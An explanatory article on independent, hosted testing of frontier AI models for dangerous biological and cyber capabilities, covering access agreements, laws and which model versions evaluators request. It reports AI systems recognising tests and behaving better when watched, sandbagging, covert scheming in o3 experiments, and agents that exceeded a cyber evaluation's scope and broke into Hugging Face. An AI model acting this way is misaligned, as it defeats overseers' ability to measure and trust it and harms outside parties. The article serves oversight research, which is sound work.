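# Hosted testing of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities by independent evaluators

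## What a hosted evaluation is and who runs one

A hosted evaluation is a test in which one organiser holds the tasks, runs an AI model on them through a remote connection or on its own servers, and scores the result. The organiser may be a government institute, a non-profit, a company or the maintainers of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. The developer is the company that trained the model and usually serves it to customers. Organisers test frontier models, the most capable of their time, to learn whether they can do things that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human guidance.

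In April 2026, for example, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.5 when SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tested it. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April to two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. It gave the later checkpoint its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work such as isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue cultures and working out why an experiment failed. Over at least ten runs, the model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly (±0.3 percentage points) and refused none. It outscored every human specialist who had taken the test, though specialists often answer only part of it.

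The score means little if the model has already seen the answers, so SecureBio keeps the questions secret from the public. The major laboratories, however, share the test through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which quotes a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) from Anthropic. As a stricter check, SecureBio keeps further tasks that no outsider sees and compares a model's scores on the two sets.

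SecureBio queried GPT-5.5 through an endpoint, the network address at which a model takes requests, while OpenAI kept the weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. An endpoint may add filters, limits or other models around the one being tested. One common addition is a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks dangerous prompts or answers. OpenAI switched off its biological classifier for the week, but the model could still refuse requests, as it had been trained to do. On a task that asked for viral DNA fragments that could evade screening by DNA-synthesis companies, the tested version refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts.

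A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so evaluators also ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. SecureBio calls this version "railfree". In the next round, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol meant for release refused the screening task outright, while the railfree version set a new record on it. The railfree version used a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient in practice.

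In the screening task the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and using tools. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and feeds results back to it. The organisers provide a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which the agent can act. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the prompts, actions and results. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, if the developer lets the organiser see it.

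A model can score low because it is weak or because the test is weak, so evaluators try to get it to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. When TIME visited the non-profit METR in 2024, researchers there were looking for the best prompts, adding useful tools and training models further on sub-skills before they judged that no model on the market could copy itself across the internet. Results can also be unreliable if a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, or underperforms on purpose, which they call sandbagging. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* named evaluation awareness as a growing worry.

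### Who holds the model, the tasks and the logs

Outside testing comes in four arrangements, and they differ mainly in who could look at, alter or lose what.

| Arrangement | Model | Tasks | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser calls the developer's endpoint | Developer | Organiser, though every prompt reaches the developer's servers | Organiser keeps the transcripts; the developer can record the same traffic |
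| The organiser runs the weights on its own servers | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
| The developer runs the organiser's test | Developer | Both | Developer |
| Outside staff work inside the developer | Developer | Outside staff, often using the developer's material | Developer, with access on agreed terms |

Tests of unreleased commercial models mostly follow the first row. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought through an API (application programming interface, the set of commands by which one program queries another). It also received a guide to OpenAI's own coding harness. In these tests, the developer does not share the model's weights, and the organiser has to trust that the endpoint serves the right model unless it finds a way to check.

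Evaluators who run the weights themselves remove that doubt and keep their prompts in-house. They can easily do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but rarely with closed models, because the weights are so valuable to their developers. Running the weights also lets evaluators study the model more deeply. They call access black-box when they see only inputs and outputs, grey-box when they see some internals or can fine-tune the model (train it further), and white-box when they can see and change everything inside.

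In the third arrangement, the outsider supplies the test and the developer does the rest. Anthropic worked this way for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *SecureBio*, a web summary of that model's evaluations, Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk included the virology test and a DNA-screening task that SecureBio had helped to develop. Strictly, this is not a hosted evaluation by an independent body, because the developer organises it. The developer draws on the outsider's expertise, but the outsider does not control how the test is run. The fourth arrangement is the newest. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would work with its internal models and systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the terms for giving the company too much control.

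### A plain case: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in July 2026, is a simple example of central hosting with nothing dangerous at stake. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral third party's testbed. Participants join as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access, with a meaningful task to perform on it, and receives careful measurements of how leading models perform on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Model providers do not see the data, so they cannot train on them. NIST takes models first come, first served, and publishes a leaderboard that gives, for each model, the dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of the score's uncertainty.

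The first three tasks are all image analysis, and none concerns dangerous capabilities. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons), 10,000 on curating human genome variants, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. In the quantum-dot task, the model looks at a patch of a measurement diagram and gives the probabilities that it shows one dot, two dots or none. The score is the mean squared difference between those probabilities and the experts' labels, so lower is better. NIST's *AITE Test Results* opens with a single entry, "Example Model 1", which scored 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.30).

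The programme is just beginning. NIST has planned four phases and will accept only a "very limited number" of further tests and models in the first. NIST also cautions in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that, with so few datasets, nobody should expect a model's results to carry over to new data and tasks. The same caution applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, where the temptation to generalise from a few hundred questions is stronger.

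### The evaluators and what they test

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by an estimate that NPR quotes, and the best-known ones have specialised.

SecureBio specialises in biology. For chemistry, the data company Scale AI has built a test with the US government's evaluation centre. Its 600 questions are dual-use, meaning that their answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally get about half of them right and the best about 67%.

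Developers turn to companies such as Irregular to test a model's hacking ability. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, one of the three suites the company ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 226 challenges built on real systems. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

METR studies how well AI models can work autonomously on long tasks, mostly in software, and whether they can do AI research. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests. It first focused on self-replication, in which a model earns money, rents computers and copies itself onto them. It now estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

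Apollo Research tests models for deception, particularly scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It measures both a model's tendency to scheme and its ability to do so, and a model that never schemes in a test may still be capable of it.

Government institutes work across several of these domains. Developers name the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart most readily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both as outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs, and said that such assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence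 (CAISSI). It belongs to NIST but is separate from the AITE programme. Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The United Kingdom and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Founded in November 2024, the network includes nine countries and the European Union and works towards shared methods of measuring advanced AI (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

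### From a score to a release decision

Most large developers have written safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or release. Outsiders can contribute at both stages by checking the developer's own tests, applying different methods to the same question, or bringing knowledge the developer lacks.

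GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. Roughly, the first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August, before deciding whether Astra met this threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it. OpenAI then judged that Astra met the threshold, so it strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated and monitored its internal use more closely, and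 encrypted the checkpoints. It released the model with those measures in place.

A count of solved challenges doesn't translate directly into such a threshold. Irregular's result of 86 out of 226 is evidence about what Astra can do, but the developer still has to decide whether it amounts to "many" hardened systems.

It is hard to tell from the public record how often an outside finding changes anything. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company documented a particular mitigation and attributed it to the finding. This excludes unannounced fixes, so the 86% figure probably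 overstates how often developers did nothing.

### Why testing gathers in few hands

The most practical reason for having a single organiser run the tests is comparison. When each developer tests its own model, the prompts, tools and number of attempts all differ, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. A single organiser can hold these things constant, but it still has to check what the endpoint adds to the model. SecureBio also measured how often GPT-5.5 refused harmful biological prompts and found it less strict than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the safety classifier that OpenAI had switched off for GPT-5.5. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about how the released model would behave.

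The need to keep tasks secret is another reason to have few evaluators, because each additional holder of the questions is another route by which they may reach training data. The shortage of qualified people also limits the number. The three biologists who manually questioned the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, for about 22 hours in total, had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, and few people have both that kind of knowledge and skill in testing AI models.

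Independence is a more limited advantage. An outside organiser has no product to sell and can choose methods the developer would not have chosen, but it depends on the developer for access. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The organiser therefore holds the unpublished tasks and their answers, has access to models without safeguards, and runs agents whose task is to attack something. Its mistakes also affect more results than a developer's would. If its harness handicaps a model or its answer key is wrong, the error enters every comparison made with that test, and outsiders who cannot see the tasks are unlikely to notice. Containment failures are equally far-reaching. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents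 in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October.

An organiser can also stop publishing for reasons unrelated to any test. The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November the US centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting informally to a White House office.

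## Obtaining access: agreements, accords and legal powers

An outside organisation can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to give it access or is legally required to. Nearly all such testing so far has depended on the developer's consent. If the developer refuses, the organisation can still test the model as an ordinary customer after its release. By then the developer has already decided to release it, and the customer endpoint includes any filters the developer has added.

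| Route | Who takes part, and since when | What an outsider gets | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US centre | OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 | Models to test before and after release | No penalty |
| Agreements with the UK institute | OpenAI and other developers that consent | Models to test before release | No penalty |
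| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer; signed June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access, for the federal government only | No penalty |
| White House accord | Six companies since September 2026 | An assessment of the company's controls | No legal penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it; published July 2025 | Model testing by an evaluator the developer chooses, with two exceptions | It must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
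| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; enforceable since August 2026 | Access for the European Commission or experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Agreements with the American and British institutes

The US centre made its first access agreements in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that promised the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so either company could legally have withheld a model.

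On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or list the model versions a company must supply, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much each company promised.

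The centre is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, but its leadership has kept changing. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that a director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days and that the next one resigned after a few months. Such turnover probably matters more when access depends on goodwill than it would under a statute.

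The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model either. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary and OpenAI as one of the first developers to make them.

An institute with access to a model may still be unable to test what it most needs to, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had addressed a weakness in the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and that external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every serious workaround they had verified. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) points out that the UK institute could not properly test that final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This slightly overstates the case,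 because the red-teamers' results are some evidence of safety, but OpenAI ran the red-teaming campaign itself and the institute could not repeat it.

Non-profits negotiate their own access with developers. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Besides access to the model, it received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot study of frontier risks.

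### Pre-release review under the June 2026 executive order

President Trump opened a second federal route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order provides for a pre-release review of models' cyber abilities, but only for developers that volunteer. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), as the order is titled, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create two things.

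Through a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

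The order allows up to 30 days of access before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer a week. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) instead describes a month of access before publication. An earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

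Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that represents developers, warns that companies may learn little about how the government evaluated their models, because agencies will share results only "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for the government's reply, and a developer has limited means of challenging a designation when it can see neither the record nor the standard.

The public knows even less about the framework, which the White House finished in August but had not released by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

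When Trump issued his AI cybersecurity order, the US centre had already done dozens of evaluations and had announced its agreements four weeks earlier. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks this when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order adds a role for the NSA and a classified test. A non-profit evaluator gets no access from the order unless a developer and the government pick it as a trusted partner.

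### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the US centre but no commitment under the accord, while Meta and Nvidia have signed the accord but have no testing agreement that the centre has announced.

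The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

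Under the accord, the external evaluator examines the company's controls, while the company itself measures what its model can do. A signatory could keep every promise in the accord without letting an outsider run a biology or hacking test on an unreleased model, although a good assessment of the controls would probably involve some testing. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose both.

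Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Head Topics reports that the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their voluntary commitments. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

### What European and state law can compel

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. Models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) are presumed to carry this risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

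Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them in-house. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. A developer may also skip it after an early and serious search for qualified evaluators if it could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

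Under the Code, the developer still picks the evaluator. The Code does not give METR or the UK institute a right to test any particular model, and a developer that finds one evaluator too demanding can look for another. Signing the Code is also optional. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and explain to the Commission how it does so.

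Article 92 of the Act comes closest to a power to compel testing. It allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It must state its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose the fine shown in the table on a developer that fails to provide access.

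The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A non-profit or company with the right skills could therefore test a model that its developer would rather not share with it. However, this power looks much weaker before a release than after one, because these duties apply mainly to models on the EU market.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside assessors, but neither, in its original form, would require developers to hand over unreleased models. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not require developers to hire them.

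### Evaluators inside the company

Under all these arrangements, outside evaluators usually receive a model and some documents. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer go further and give them "ongoing, employee-like access", Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

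Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about its development and deployment, and talk to employees directly. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which they could not do just by querying a model through an endpoint. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

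Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that one candidate was METR, which would fund its own participation. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent".

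OpenAI had already allowed outsiders onto its premises. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit then went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in all, Mother Jones reports. That was too little time for the amount of material, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

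The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are longer and more specific. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

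- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will make separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
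- Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI performs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training and help to debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a technical partner's than an examiner's.

OpenAI's agreements limit evaluators' access. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and it can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In a proposal published in October, METR had asked for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on the same questions would have, and OpenAI acknowledges that its agreement with METR is narrower. The criticism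 from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is based on these limits.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reads the same terms more generously. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the investigations are valuable, but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged in September. His reading seems fairer. Assessors get four months with access to checkpoints and training data, much more than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. But the company chooses which staff they may question, a restriction that employees would not normally face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for oversight and for resolving disputes, which will matter most when an assessor asks for something the company would rather withhold.

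### Whether access should stay voluntary

Developers have good reasons to be selective about evaluators. The best is security, because evaluators may hold models without guardrails and run agents that can accidentally do damage. On 3 August 2026, the UK institute told OpenAI that its models were among those that had exceeded the scope of a cyber evaluation begun on 25 July. OpenAI has since called for better monitoring, clearer conditions for stopping a test and quicker notice of incidents. A developer could not insist on such precautions if it had to admit every applicant.

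Outside testing also takes up staff time. Engineers have to set up special endpoints, explain the company's tools and answer questions, often in the last weeks before a release, when they are busiest. Delay hurts companies too, which explains why those that accepted federal review in principle still argued over whether it should last 14 days or 90.

Supporters of mandates reply that voluntary access leaves the bargaining power with the developer. The developer decides who tests, which version they get and when they must finish, and an evaluator that objects may be refused access next time. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). It is unusual for the party under examination to write such principles, though some of them may be sensible. Voluntary access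 also fails where testing matters most, because a developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence about advanced AI rather than have to rely on faith in institutions.

The security argument is a reason to restrict who may test and under what conditions, but not to leave those decisions to the developer. A government could instead approve a small number of evaluators, inspect their security and require developers to admit them. Such a law would need evaluators with enough staff and equipment to use their rights. On its present budget, the US centre could not test every frontier model before release, whatever powers Congress gave it.

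## Choosing the model versions, information and time to ask for

Once a developer has agreed to a test, the evaluator has to say what it needs, often before seeing the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide the request into access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote their taxonomy because the EU Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice.

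Getting more of one thing in the request only partly makes up for getting too little of another. An evaluator with five days cannot read hundreds of pages of internal reports. Deeper access to the model can save some time, because certain measurements then need fewer runs. But an evaluator who can only query the model from outside will rarely find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), even with internal documents.

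### Which version answers which question

| What to ask for | What the evaluator can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Several checkpoints | Whether abilities or refusals changed during training, and whether an early result still holds for the version meant for release | Unreleased models and the pace of the developer's work |
| Production version with all safeguards | What a customer could get out of the model | Little that customers will not soon see |
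| Version with safety classifiers off | Whether the model itself refuses once someone gets past the filter | A model with one layer of protection missing |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | A model that would help its user to attack someone |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Reasoning text that a competitor could use to train its own model |
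| Log-probabilities | How likely the model was to give an answer that it did not happen to give | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out an ability that safety training suppressed | Working methods for removing safeguards |
| Activations | Whether the model registers something internally that it does not write down | Material for reconstructing parts of the model |

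One version is rarely enough, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the same checkpoint that differed only in their safeguards. On a task about evading DNA-synthesis screening, the production variants refused every request and the railfree variant refused none. A tester given only the production and railfree variants would have concluded that the model was capable and its safeguards worked.

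The variant with only the biological classifiers turned off refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. The classifiers were therefore providing nearly all the protection, and the model would have mostly complied with a user who evaded them or a trusted customer for whom OpenAI had turned them off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

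In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 often refused even with its biological classifier off. It refused on most of a set of nine protein-design tasks and in every run of the planning task, so SecureBio could conclude little from the few runs that remained. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should therefore ask for the helpful-only version by name.

OpenAI has also given helpful-only models to specialists who were not running a fixed test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists tried complete scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

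Results from a model tested without its safeguards are weak evidence of how the released product behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-6.2 Astra and two earlier models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns readers not to take the results as a measure of the models in public use.

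### What repeated sampling can miss

A black-box evaluator can learn about a model only by sampling, and each sample is just one of the many answers the model might have given to a prompt. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 1% of its attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so an evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably record that the model cannot do the task. The evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who can easily check each answer might well make that many.

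Log-probabilities reduce this problem for short answers. They are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives a 30% probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question, ten samples estimate that figure with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, while the log-probabilities give it directly. They help much less with agents, because a hacking task has no single correct string whose probability the evaluator can look up. A model that reasons before it answers also needs repeated sampling, since each chain of thought can lead to a different probability.

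More attempts do not help if the evaluator's prompts never bring out the ability. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so the result depends on which elicitation techniques the evaluator happens to try. Safety training may also have suppressed a skill that the model still has. With fine-tuning access, the evaluator can supply examples and train the model on them. If a few examples bring the skill back, the model probably already had it, but a large number might have taught it the skill.

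With white-box access, the evaluator can also change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and see whether its behaviour changes. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output, to search systematically for an input that defeats the safeguards. Researchers with white-box access have found harmful behaviours that black-box testing missed, but mostly in open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

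### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Four months later, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, that tests for loss of control would soon be unreliable without white-box access. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. The argument is based on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave better in a test than in use. A black-box evaluator can look for signs of this recognition in the chain of thought, if the developer shares it, but the model may recognise the test without any sign appearing there.

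Apollo had already measured how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, in a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model mid-run. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary access can at best read the chain of thought, and cannot edit it and have the model continue from there.

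The evidence for unwritten awareness of being tested comes from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular pattern in a model's activations, with a tool that puts activations into words. It found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. With a newer tool for putting activations into words, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases where the model never mentioned a test. It also suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase.

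Apollo concludes that evaluators should at least get access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also asks for steerable endpoints, which would let an evaluator turn down a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did. If the developer's own team used a form of access, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the equivalent unless the developer can show that those evaluators don't need it.

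The argument is stronger for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it knows. The o3 experiment measured covert behaviour and doesn't show that a model would hide its knowledge of virology when it recognised a virology test. A model could hide that knowledge by sandbagging, but this claim needs separate evidence. Apollo's figures also don't fully support its advice that evaluators assume awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Apollo has an interest in the outcome too, since it would be among the evaluators receiving the access.

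Parity is the easiest of its demands to defend. A developer that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests has already built the tool and evidently thinks the results are useful. Without access to that tool, outsiders can't repeat the developer's most informative experiment or check its figures, including the 6.5% on which Apollo relies.

### What information to ask for

Evaluators can settle some uncertainties more easily by reading a document than by running many tests. For instance, a model may decline a dangerous question because of an instruction in its system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four kinds, each of which a developer can disclose in more or less detail.

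An evaluator can use information about training data to judge which dangerous skills to expect. A list of excluded topics helps, but estimates of how much hazardous material the filters missed would be more useful, because the evaluator could aim its questions at those gaps.

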